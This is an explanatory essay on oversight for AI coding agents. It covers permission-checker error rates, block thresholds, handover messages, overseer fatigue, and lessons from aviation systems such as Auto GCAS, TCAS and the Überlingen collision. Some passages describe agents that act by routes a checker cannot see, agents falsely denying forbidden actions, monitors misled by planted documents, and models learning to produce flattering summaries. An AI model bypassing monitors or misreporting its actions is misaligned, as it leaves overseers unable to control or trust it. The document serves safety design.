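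The formula assumes that a block always prevents the harm. If it works only half the time, the threshold roughly doubles. The stakes also vary between actions, so one threshold won't suit them all. If recovering from the loss of a customer database would take 60,000 minutes, the threshold for blocking its deletion is below 0.002%, and it's simpler to block every command that would delete it unless the user has named the database.

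Applying the formula also requires an accurate probability. Auto mode's checker answers only yes or no, so Anthropic sets its threshold indirectly, through instructions such as to lean towards blocking. Other models do give a probability, but they may have been trained on data in which half the actions were harmful. A score of 50% from such a model means that the evidence doesn't change the odds that the action is harmful. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful in ordinary use, the probability is therefore still 0.1%. A designer has to check how often actions with a given score turn out to be harmful in ordinary use.

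### Rare harms and two-stage checking

Anthropic published error rates for both stages of auto mode's checker in March 2026. The second stage reconsiders only the actions that the first one flags.

| | False-block rate (10,000 real actions) | Miss rate (52 real overeager actions) | Miss rate (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

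Suppose one checked action in 1,000 is harmful and the miss rates on the real overeager actions apply. Then 100 out of 100,000 checked actions are harmful. The times below use the same 1 minute and 600 minutes as before, and I rounded only the final figures.

| | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Share of blocks that are correct | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0 | 0 | – | 60,000 |
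| First stage alone | 93 | 8,500 | 1% | 12,500 |
| Both stages | 83 | 400 | 17% | 10,600 |

Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even at a false-block rate of 0.4%, about five in six blocks are mistaken.

The first stage quickly clears more than 91,000 of the actions, leaving about 8,600 for the second stage's slower reasoning. The second stage then releases about 8,100 of those, and about 10 of the released actions (0.13%) are harmful. This is just under the 0.17% threshold, so with these figures, releasing them loses less time than blocking them. If a miss lost more than about 780 minutes, blocking everything the first stage flags would lose less time. The second stage also can't catch the seven harmful actions that the first one missed, because it never examines them.

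These conclusions depend on very few cases. The two miss rates differ by only about five of the 52 overeager actions, and the true miss rate for the two stages combined could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 11% in Anthropic's later experiment came from clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to judge. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

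A false block in auto mode usually takes less than a minute of anyone's time. The agent learns why the checker refused and tries another way. But after three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and a person has to step in. With the first stage alone, harmless work would reach 20 refusals after about 235 checked actions. Adding the second stage raises that to about 5,000, so people would have to step in much less often.

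### Waiting for better evidence

Evidence often improves as the harm gets closer, as it did for the readout that Fayyazi and colleagues trained on agents' internal states. But a monitor that only warns can't wait until the last moment, because a person needs time to respond.

Waiting gives an agent better evidence that a person needs help but leaves less time to act. For example, ten seconds from a hillside, a pilot on a low attack run and a pilot who has passed out may be on the same path, so a warning will often be false. Two seconds from the hillside, a conscious pilot will normally have pulled up, so if the pilot hasn't, that is evidence that something is wrong. By then a warning is too late, but an agent that can fly the recovery itself may still have time.

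Some pilots can't respond to a warning, no matter when it comes. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), a pilot who blacks out under high acceleration is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover.

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), propose that the system should take over only when it has a better chance of avoiding the ground than an average pilot would in the time that remains. This rules out taking over early from a pilot who could still reliably avoid the ground, even if the system predicts with near certainty that the current path leads into a mountain.

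### How Auto GCAS decides to pull up

Auto GCAS entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014, after almost three decades of research. It repeats the same calculation throughout the flight:

1. It takes the aircraft's position, speed and orientation from the navigation system.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. On the F-16, the recovery is a roll to wings-level and a pull-up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
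3. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety margin.
4. If the path stays clear of the margin, it does nothing. If the path touches the margin, it flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) explains this method of prediction, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the F-16's manoeuvre. The system checks whether a recovery would still work, so a pilot can dive straight at a target without triggering it, as long as there is room to pull out.

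The system has to wait until an alert pilot would have acted, but intervene while recovery is still possible. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot who worked on it, told Aviation Today that testing put the limit for an alert pilot at 1.5 seconds. If the pilot hasn't reacted by then, the system can treat the situation as an emergency.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the developers of Auto GCAS measured what pilots would tolerate. Pilots flew towards terrain in varied conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They then rated their anxiety, so the developers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The *nuisance budget* is the time between the moment when pilots stop regarding a recovery as a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible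 recovery would just clear the ground. Auto GCAS must start its recovery in that interval.

Earlier developers measured nuisance by height above the ground. Time works better because 500 feet is plenty of room in level flight but very little in a steep dive. Lyons and colleagues found that a single equation could approximate the acceptable timing for all aircraft, provided the recovery used a large share of what the aircraft could do.

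### Putting collision avoidance last

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, avoid impeding the pilot, and prevent collisions. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that preventing collisions comes last because pilots will switch off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them unprotected. Needless pull-ups can also distract or disorient a pilot, creating the danger the system is supposed to prevent.

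Under the requirements in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) must not begin a recovery during aerial refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually, choose a level of protection or turn the system off. The designers accepted that each of these exceptions leaves some crashes the system won't prevent.

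LeClair and colleagues suggest a way to check the first requirement, borrowed from systems that prevent mid-air collisions. Their *risk ratio* is

(crashes the system can't prevent + crashes it fails to prevent + crashes it causes) / crashes without the system.

A ratio below 1 means the system reduces crashes overall. If 100 crashes would have happened without it, 8 of those still happen, and it causes 2 more, the ratio is 0.1. But the ratio doesn't count nuisances, so a system that constantly interrupts pilots could still score very well.

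LeClair and colleagues propose separate limits for light aircraft. In cruise at 1,000 feet or more above mountainous terrain, the goal is no more than one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours. For continuous flight very close to mountains, they would allow up to one per ten hours. They set stricter limits for activations that create a risk of collision because of a fault, such as an error in the terrain map. These should occur no more than once per 10,000 hours near airports and once per 100,000 hours elsewhere. A pilot may need to correct a pull-up in the wrong place immediately, but can usually ignore one that comes a little early.

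### What pilots thought of it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about Auto GCAS. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen in testing, and its recovery manoeuvre, which matched their training. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as an activation approaches, so the take-over doesn't surprise the pilot. Lyons and colleagues note that pilots could misuse the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

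This is a small set of interviews with people who had unusual experience of the system. One of the researchers, Mark Skoog of NASA, had worked on it. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, Skoog says that pilots resisted the system at first but changed their minds within weeks of its introduction. Data on how many pilots leave it switched on would be more convincing, because they have that choice on every flight.

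### The record of saves

In 2022, the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, a count The Aviationist repeated in November 2025. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, so one aircraft must have carried two. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The totals differ partly because the organisations last counted at different times, and partly because they disagree about what counts as a save.

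Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes the three F-22 cases. In June 2020, a disoriented pilot over Alaska had rolled partly upside down and was descending at about 600 miles per hour when the system pulled the aircraft up. Lockheed Martin counts only this case as a confirmed F-22 save. The Air Force Safety Center also counts a dive towards the Pacific in 2021 and a descent over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016. In the 2016 case, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered without further help.

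The F-22 also uses a simpler version, in which the pilot sets a fixed minimum altitude. The Safety Center says this makes it more debatable whether an activation saved the aircraft, since an aircraft can drop below that altitude while the pilot still has time to recover.

The crash record is better evidence than a count of saves, which relies on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Lockheed Martin's page attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a working aircraft hit the ground, and the FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 system had gone more than eight years without such a crash. The often-quoted figure of 98% is weaker evidence because it is the share of past accidents that the designers expected the system to prevent. Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin gives a count of needless recoveries in service alongside its count of saves, so the public record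 has much better evidence of the system's benefits than of its drawbacks.

The US Navy's Super Hornets already warn pilots about terrain, but the Navy says automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal accidents over the past two decades. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the Navy was about to start fitting the jets with an automatic recovery system.

### How false alarms defeat a monitor

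When most alarms are false, ignoring them is nearly always the right decision, and each false alarm reinforces the habit. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main weakness of the ground-collision technology of the time, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them. Hook and colleagues add that some pilots disabled the warnings.

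Pilots also sometimes disregard direct instructions from TCAS II, which tells them how to avoid another aircraft. In questionnaires, they reported deliberately not following the commanded manoeuvre in 24.7% of cases. False alarms may not explain all of these cases, since some pilots may have had good reasons, such as being able to see the other aircraft. Claude Code users who switch off permission checks are reacting to a similar stream of mostly needless interruptions.

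A designer can account for this effect when setting the threshold for blocking an action. Suppose that one false block in 1,000 annoys a user enough to switch off auto mode's checker for the next 100,000 checked actions. In the earlier example, going without the checker for that long loses 49,400 more minutes than using it. Each false block then loses an average of about 49 minutes on top of the time it wastes directly, and the threshold rises from 0.17% to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it can be sensible to rank "do not impede" above "avoid collision", since a monitor that lets a few more dangers through may prevent more harm over its lifetime if people leave it on.

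False alarms can return when engineers move a successful design to a new setting. Hook and colleagues tested NASA's ground-collision software for light aircraft on a simulated Cessna 172. Its protection rate was 98.45% across more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But when they then ran the software on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have taken over needlessly at least once in 34% of them, mostly near airports.

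Part of the difficulty is that light aircraft can't climb as steeply as fighters, so a recovery has to start earlier, while the pilot may still have everything under control. Light aircraft also routinely fly close to the ground, for example when practising landings. In one month's recordings, blocking activations around runways raised the share of flights without any activation from 40% to 66%. But there were still about two activations per flight hour, and the software offered no protection inside the blocked zones. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers had to estimate each aircraft's orientation from position data and left out the wind, but these errors are unlikely to account for activations in a third of flights.

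### Where the Auto GCAS approach carries over

Harm is unusually easy to define for Auto GCAS, because the ground is in a known place and an aircraft either clears it or doesn't. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes how researchers have extended this approach to avoid other aircraft, no-fly zones and bad weather, all of which a computer can represent as regions to stay out of.

Some software hazards also have boundaries that a program can calculate. A monitor could leave a coding agent alone until its next purchase would exceed a spending limit, or until a command would delete the only copy of a file. Most harmful actions are harder to define. Deleting a folder may be what the user wanted or a disaster, depending on who owns the folder and what the user said. A monitor can't calculate those facts, and waiting until the last moment won't reveal them.

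Waiting is worthwhile only if the monitor can still reliably recover afterwards. The monitor on an F-16 can wait because the plane can pull up so hard. In software, a snapshot can make recovery possible, as it does in Caper, the checker Wu and colleagues built. When an action can't be undone, such as sending out a password, a monitor has to judge earlier, on weaker evidence, and accept that it will block more harmless actions by mistake.

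The pilot's failure to react is also useful evidence for Auto GCAS, because the pilot is flying the aircraft and would normally pull up. But a developer who hasn't stopped a coding agent may just be away from the keyboard. The developer's silence is little evidence of whether the action is harmful, so the monitor shouldn't treat it as either approval or an emergency.

Realistic tests are also much easier to create for ground collisions than for overeager actions. One Auto GCAS test programme carried out about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions to use in measuring how often its checker missed such actions.

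Automatic take-over may not be worth having even when the hazard is well defined. Flynn predicted that it would spread to airliners, but Boeing told Aviation Today that it had found no economic or safety benefit and that its policy was to keep the pilot in full control during these manoeuvres. Airbus wasn't pursuing it either. Airliners have a second pilot and don't make the violent turns that cause fighter pilots to black out, so the system would prevent fewer crashes and could still cause harm.

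Designers need to take the most care with the ranking of requirements when they apply it to other systems. Auto GCAS does nothing when it is unsure, which is sensible because a trained pilot is usually flying the aircraft safely. A permission checker that did the same would often leave the action without an effective check, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. If the checker can't determine whether an irreversible action is acceptable, it should block the action or ask the user a specific question about it.

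## Passing control between people and agents without conflict

When a monitoring agent blocks an action, the task is still unfinished. The task agent can look for another way, a person can decide what to do, or the process can stop. Each of these passes control to someone or something else. This causes problems if the new controller isn't ready, or if two controllers act at once and neither knows what the other has done.

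### After a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the task agent normally decides what to do next. Anthropic instructs it to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, for example because a script started Claude Code overnight, it ends the process instead.

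OpenAI stops Codex after the reviewer denies three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed. Both counts cover a single *turn*, which is the work Codex does in response to one message. If the reviewer takes too long to answer, Codex sends the agent a message that the delay does not prove the action was unsafe. A user who disagrees with a denial can pick the action from a list and allow one retry.

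These limits catch different behaviour, so a designer could use both. In OpenAI's own use, the reviewer denies about 1% of requests. At that rate, ten denials in 50 reviews would almost never happen by chance, however long the agent worked. An agent whose every sixth request was refused could continue indefinitely under that limit, but auto mode would stop it after 120 checked actions. However, auto mode's limit also eventually stops agents that have done nothing wrong, because occasional false blocks add up over a long session.

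When auto mode reaches its limit, it prompts the user, but Anthropic's testers stopped only 14% of dangerous commands when shown this kind of prompt. An agent that has just been refused three times in a row is also more likely than usual to be attempting something harmful. The prompt should therefore show what the checker refused and why, so the user doesn't mistake it for a routine request.

### How many agents one person can answer for

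In OpenAI's illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, which gives a rough idea of how much work reaches a person. Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Suppose a company runs 100 such agents, each taking 1,000 actions an hour. They produce 30 questions an hour, which would occupy one person full time at two minutes each. If a person had to approve all the reviewed actions, the same agents would produce 7,200 prompts an hour. At 16 seconds each, the median for a short prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the company would need 32 people working full time on approvals.

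One person can't actually handle 100 agents, though, because questions don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, queueing theory gives the average wait before the person starts on a question as

answer time × load / (1 − load),

where the load is the share of the person's time that the questions take up. The formula assumes that most answers are quick and a few take much longer (an exponential distribution). With an average answer time of two minutes, the waits are:

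| Agents | Questions per hour | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 80 | 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 90 | 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95 | 28.5 | 95% | 38 minutes |
| 99 | 29.7 | 99% | 3 hours 18 minutes |

If every answer took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long. Real queues grow more slowly than this, but only because waiting agents are idle and ask no further questions. With a second person sharing the queue from 100 agents, the average wait would be about 40 seconds.

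The calculation's more serious weakness is that it treats the questions as unrelated. If a shared server fails and 40 agents ask about it at once, the last one waits 78 minutes, unless the system detects that all 40 need the same answer. OpenAI's ratios also depend on how the company set up its sandbox and what its staff were doing, so another company should count its own questions before deciding how many people to hire.

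An 18-minute queue may be acceptable for questions that can wait, such as whether to delete an old branch. But the person has to notice which questions are urgent, and they can fail to do so even when the workload looks small. Two aircraft collided on the night of 1 July 2002 while the air traffic controller in Zurich responsible for them was handling only three.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

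A Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching each other at right angles, both at about 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, the system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. When two aircraft with TCAS are about to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The last minute went as follows, according to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official account by Germany's air accident investigators:

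| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly. |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev starts to descend. At the same moment, TCAS tells its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's captain obeys about two seconds later. |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
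| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on TCAS. The controller doesn't notice, because another crew is calling at the same time. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people on board died. The controller had noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but the BFU found that his instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an account on an aviation company's blog, quotes the investigators as finding that the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

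The rules contradicted each other on which instruction to follow. The Tupolev's flight manual made air traffic control the most important means of avoiding collisions. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, but also told pilots they must follow the system's instructions. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international flight rules, let pilots use their best judgment. The BFU objected that a pilot has no better basis for this decision than TCAS does. In October 2002, it recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller had said, unless doing so was too dangerous. ICAO changed its rules accordingly in November 2003, according to MiGFlug.

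### A fixed order of precedence

The main lesson for a hybrid system is that every controller should know beforehand whose instruction prevails when instructions conflict. It also matters whose instruction the designers choose. TCAS had more up-to-date information than the controller in Zurich. Even if he had been watching his screen, it would not have shown the Boeing descending until 21:35:12, 16 seconds after TCAS instructed the Boeing's crew to descend.

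Another reason to put TCAS first is that it gave instructions to both crews, while the controller told the Boeing's crew nothing about the conflict. If the rule had been to follow the controller whenever the controller and TCAS disagreed, the Tupolev would have descended, as it did. The Boeing's crew, having heard only TCAS, would have seen no disagreement and descended too. A rule of precedence has to work for someone who has heard only one of the instructions. A rule that put TCAS first would have given both crews compatible orders.

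Whoever loses precedence also needs to know that they have lost it. ICAO already told air traffic controllers to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but the rule depended on the crew making a radio call and the controller hearing it while both were busy. The Boeing's crew made their call 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction. The BFU therefore recommended that aircraft send TCAS instructions to the ground automatically. A permission checker's block should likewise appear at once on the screen of anyone who could countermand it, whether or not the task agent mentions it.

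In software, any controller's "stop" can often override any other controller's "go", a simpler rule that aircraft can't use. This works even when the controllers can't communicate, provided that stopping is safe. Designers then need a separate rule for who may restart the work. They can also enforce the order of precedence in code, whereas aviation relies on pilots to comply, and pilots don't always do so.

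### Hazard analysis with several controllers

Many traditional safety analyses look for parts that might break. At Überlingen, TCAS worked as designed, and the collision came from its instructions combined with the controller's. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed a method for finding such problems before they happen. It is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a matter of control. In this model, an accident happens when the controllers fail to keep the system within safe limits. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that this can happen even when no component has failed.

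The method itself is STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, and it has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the *control structure*, which shows each controller, the actions it can take and the feedback it receives. Include each controller's *process model*, meaning what it believes about the system, and how it chooses actions on the basis of those beliefs.
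3. For each action, look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) lists four ways this can happen. The controller may take the action when it shouldn't, fail to take it when it should, take it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, and add requirements that prevent it.

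*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) points out that no designer would include an action that was always unsafe, so the circumstances matter. For example, "descend" is a good instruction for avoiding another aircraft unless that aircraft is descending too.

Ordinary STPA examines one controller's action at a time, so it can miss hazards that two controllers create together. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) extends STPA to teams of people and machines. It describes nine things that such teams do, including sharing and transferring authority over an action and keeping their understanding of the situation consistent. Its main addition is to examine unsafe combinations of actions. Two controllers with two possible actions each produce 16 combinations of acting and not acting. There are also eight orderings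 to check, such as one controller starting an action before the other has finished.

The number of combinations grows fast. Three controllers with four actions each already have 4,096, so Kopeikin and colleagues wrote an algorithm that automates part of the search. Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, applied the finished method to crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together and found possible causes of accidents that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but it is one case study by the method's inventor, and finding more possible causes may not prevent more accidents.

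### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent is converting an online shop's order database to a new format. A developer and a monitoring agent can each *pause* the conversion, which also closes the shop, or *restore* the last backup and reopen it. The loss to prevent is the loss of customers' orders. The control structure might look like this:

| | Developer | Monitoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Pause, restore | Pause, restore |
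| What it believes about the system | Which records matter, and whether customers are ordering | How many records there should be, and what a valid one looks like |
| Feedback | A dashboard that updates every five minutes | Direct counts from the database |

Most of the 16 combinations are harmless in most circumstances. These are some that could be unsafe if the conversion has started to damage records:

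| Developer | Monitoring agent | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Does nothing | Each leaves it to the other, and the damage spreads. |
| Pauses | Pauses | Neither restores the backup, because each thinks the other is repairing the damage. The shop stays closed. |
| Does nothing | Restores | The conversion is still running and damages the restored records. |
| Restores | Restores | The shop reopens after the first restoration, and the second wipes out the new orders. |
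| Pauses | Restores | This is safe if the pause comes first. Otherwise the conversion may damage records that the agent has already restored. |

The next step is to ask how each of these could happen. For example, the double restoration could happen if the monitoring agent restores the backup and posts a message in a chat channel that the developer isn't watching. The developer's dashboard, which can be up to five minutes out of date, still shows damaged records, so the developer restores the backup again. Both acted sensibly on what they knew, much like the controller in Zurich with his outdated screen.

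The analysis leads to requirements that can be met without a better model or a more careful developer. The software should refuse to start a restoration until the conversion confirms that it has stopped, and it should allow only one restoration at a time. The restore button should show when someone last used it. To keep each controller from leaving the problem to the other, the monitoring agent should pause the conversion as soon as it finds damage, and the developer should be responsible for deciding whether to restore.

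One step of STPA fits a permission checker less well. The analyst must describe how each controller chooses its actions, which nobody can do exactly for a language model. The analyst can still assume that the model will sometimes make each kind of error and design the rest of the system to handle those errors. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA to AI by listing AI-specific causes for each part of a simple control loop. It leaves systems with several AI agents, or with people and AI as joint controllers, for later work, so designers of shared control have less ready-made guidance than they need.

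### How long a person needs to take over

A fixed order of precedence doesn't help much if the person who receives control isn't ready for it. The best measurements of this readiness come from cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and ask the driver to take over when those conditions end. The *takeover time* runs from that request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, and the *time budget* is how long the car allows for the takeover.

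*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how control passes between drivers and automated vehicles. It cites a large analysis of 520 cases from the literature, in which takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds overall, with individual averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds. A minority of drivers take far longer than the rest, so a time budget based on the average would leave the slowest drivers in danger.

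Researchers often give drivers seven seconds to take over, and Mercedes-Benz gives them ten. Allowing much more time can also do harm, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm and go back to what they were doing. Liang and colleagues recommend predicting how long the driver will need in the particular situation and adding a margin.

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) studied how much time drivers should have left after taking control. They had 57 people take over from a simulated car in nine situations, each with seven seconds' notice. Driving was safest and most comfortable when drivers had about five or six seconds left. But because everyone had the same notice, the drivers with the most time left were those who reacted fastest. They may have been better or more alert drivers, so the time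 left may explain only part of the result. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, came closer to colliding and felt that they had less time.

A developer taking over from a coding agent usually has an advantage over a driver, because the agent can pause and wait. If the pause does no harm, nobody has to guess how much time the developer will need. But a developer's first keystroke, like a driver's first turn of the wheel, does not show that the person understands the situation. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took more than half a minute just to judge one request with its history on the screen. Someone repairing a half-finished conversion will need much longer, so the monitoring agent should stabilize the system before asking for help.

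### What a handover message must contain

The Überlingen investigation describes a good handover and a bad one. Shortly before the collision, the Boeing's copilot wanted to go to the toilet and gave control to the captain, who confirmed it one second later. The handover in the Zurich control room was much less clear. Technicians' work on the radar system that night had switched off a visual warning of conflicts between aircraft. The departing supervisor mentioned the work only in general terms, and neither controller on the night shift had read the written notice, which didn't explain the effects. One controller then went to rest, as was customary, and the other didn't know that the visual warning was off. It would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision.

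The BFU concluded that the briefing should have covered planned work that was out of the ordinary, the hazards it created and anything else unusual. For an agent that passes control to a person, the message should contain:

- what is happening now, and whether anything is still running;
- why the agent is handing over, including the rule or reading that triggered it;
- what the agents have already done, and which of those steps nobody can undo;
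- what the agent couldn't check, and which safeguards are switched off;
- what the person has to decide, by when, and what happens if they don't answer.

In the database example, a useful message might read: "The conversion is paused at order 41,200 of 60,000. Of the converted orders, 312 have no delivery address. The shop is closed to customers. A backup from 14:05 is available but has not been restored. Payment records have not been checked. Do you want to restore the backup or resume the conversion? Nothing will change until you answer." This takes a few seconds to read, and the developer can look up the details.

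Software should fill in as many of these facts as possible from logs, because the task agent may have misunderstood what happened. Fayyazi and colleagues also found that agents sometimes falsely deny having done something forbidden. The person should have to confirm that they have taken control, as the Boeing's captain did. Until then, the monitoring agent should assume that it is still responsible for keeping the system safe.

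### Whether agents wear down their overseers

A clear message still needs a reader who can judge it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that working with agents gradually takes away that ability. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point that operators lose the skills they need for taking over, and their argument goes roughly like this:

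1. The user of an agent has to do their own job while also judging a fast stream of plans, commands and results. Most of these are fine, so the user falls back on quick rules of thumb, such as approving whatever sounds confident.
2. Because the agent does the underlying work, the user gets less practice at it. Experienced people lose their skills, and beginners may never acquire them.
3. The user then becomes worse at noticing the agent's mistakes, especially rare ones that take expertise to recognise.
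4. If developers count approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, that model may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as smooth summaries that leave out the difficulties. This makes careful review harder still.

Nobody has to intend the last step. It follows whenever developers reward approval and approval stops being a sign of good work.

Steps 1 and 2 have the most support. Interviews, surveys and experiments suggest that people review agents' work less carefully than they think they should. But much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for lasting damage concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or comes from users' own accounts. They cite no study that measured the same people's ability to oversee agents before and after months of doing it. They describe the training loop as a possibility, and it would depend on how each developer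 uses approval data. Passi also worked on two of the studies discussed earlier, so this evidence is not entirely independent of them.

The paper also answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work goes on. The survey by Salerno and colleagues gives this reply some support, since a third of the practitioners said they had become less careful over time. The second objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that explanations help only people who read them critically, and that no screen can make up for a long shift or a manager who rewards speed. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that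 nobody has demonstrated this, and that laws and safety policies require oversight now.

Their remedies address attention, which fades within a session and recovers with rest, and skill, which fades over months and recovers only with practice. For attention, they suggest enforced breaks, shifts, and grouping related actions so that the person reviews them together. Software can check whatever needs no human judgment. At important decisions, the system can prompt people to write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to say what evidence would change their mind. For skill, they suggest that people regularly do the underlying task without AI and train in spotting an agent's typical errors.

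Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the overseer. A reviewer may have stopped reading if their review time falls while their approval rate stays the same, or if their review time doesn't rise when the actions become more complicated. An organisation can test for this by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call *canaries*, and can arrange a break or retraining for people who miss them. A monitoring agent could run these checks as well as watching the task agent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data to rate staff. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also learn to wait before they click.

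Few of these remedies have been tried on people who oversee AI agents, and some have drawbacks. Users may dislike systems that make them think harder, even when those systems reduce mistakes. Saving people's attention also conflicts with keeping them in practice. A permission checker that takes over routine approvals lets the person focus on the few cases that need attention, but those cases are hard, and the person has had less practice at handling them. The organisation therefore has to provide practice separately and allow time for it.

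The staffing calculation should include that time. Suppose the person who answers agents' questions spends a quarter of the day on breaks and unassisted work while a colleague covers, and the company wants questions to take up at most 80% of the remaining time. If questions from 100 agents would fill the whole day, that person can handle questions from 60.

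## Keeping oversight working when a part fails

A monitoring agent can fail like any other part of a system, and the people who rely on it may not notice, because an agent that has stopped working can look the same as one that has found no problems. The designer therefore has to plan how each kind of failure will be detected and what the rest of the system will do in the meantime.

### Six ways a monitor fails

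| Failure | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The checker has crashed, or a user has switched it off | The task agent's log contains actions with no verdict |
| Late | The verdict or warning comes too late to prevent the harm | Timeouts increase, or verdicts carry later times than the actions |
| Blind to part of the system | The agent deletes a file by a route the checker doesn't cover | Files, accounts or bills change with no matching request to the checker |
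| Wrong | The checker has the evidence it needs and still approves a harmful command | An expert who reads the same evidence disagrees, or the verdict changes when someone reruns the case |
| Misled | A planted document or the agent's own account contains a false statement | The reason given for the verdict conflicts with a record the agent can't edit |
| Wrong together with the person | Both take "clean up" as permission to delete | Nothing at the time, because agreement looks like success |

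Detecting that a monitor is absent or can't see some activity requires comparing its log with a second record. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes keeping two such records. Ordinary security software records that a program started or a file changed, while the coding agent's log records the user's request, the approval decision and the result. A deletion that appears only in the security software's record probably bypassed the reviewer.

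People usually discover the joint failure in the last row only through the harm it causes, a later audit, or a planted test case. Designers often underestimate how common it is because they multiply the two miss rates.

### Why the second safeguard adds less than expected

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the checker missed 116 dangerous commands and the testers missed 910. There were 110 commands that both missed, compared with about 100 (910 × 116 / 1,053) expected if the misses were independent.

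| | Expected if independent | Observed |
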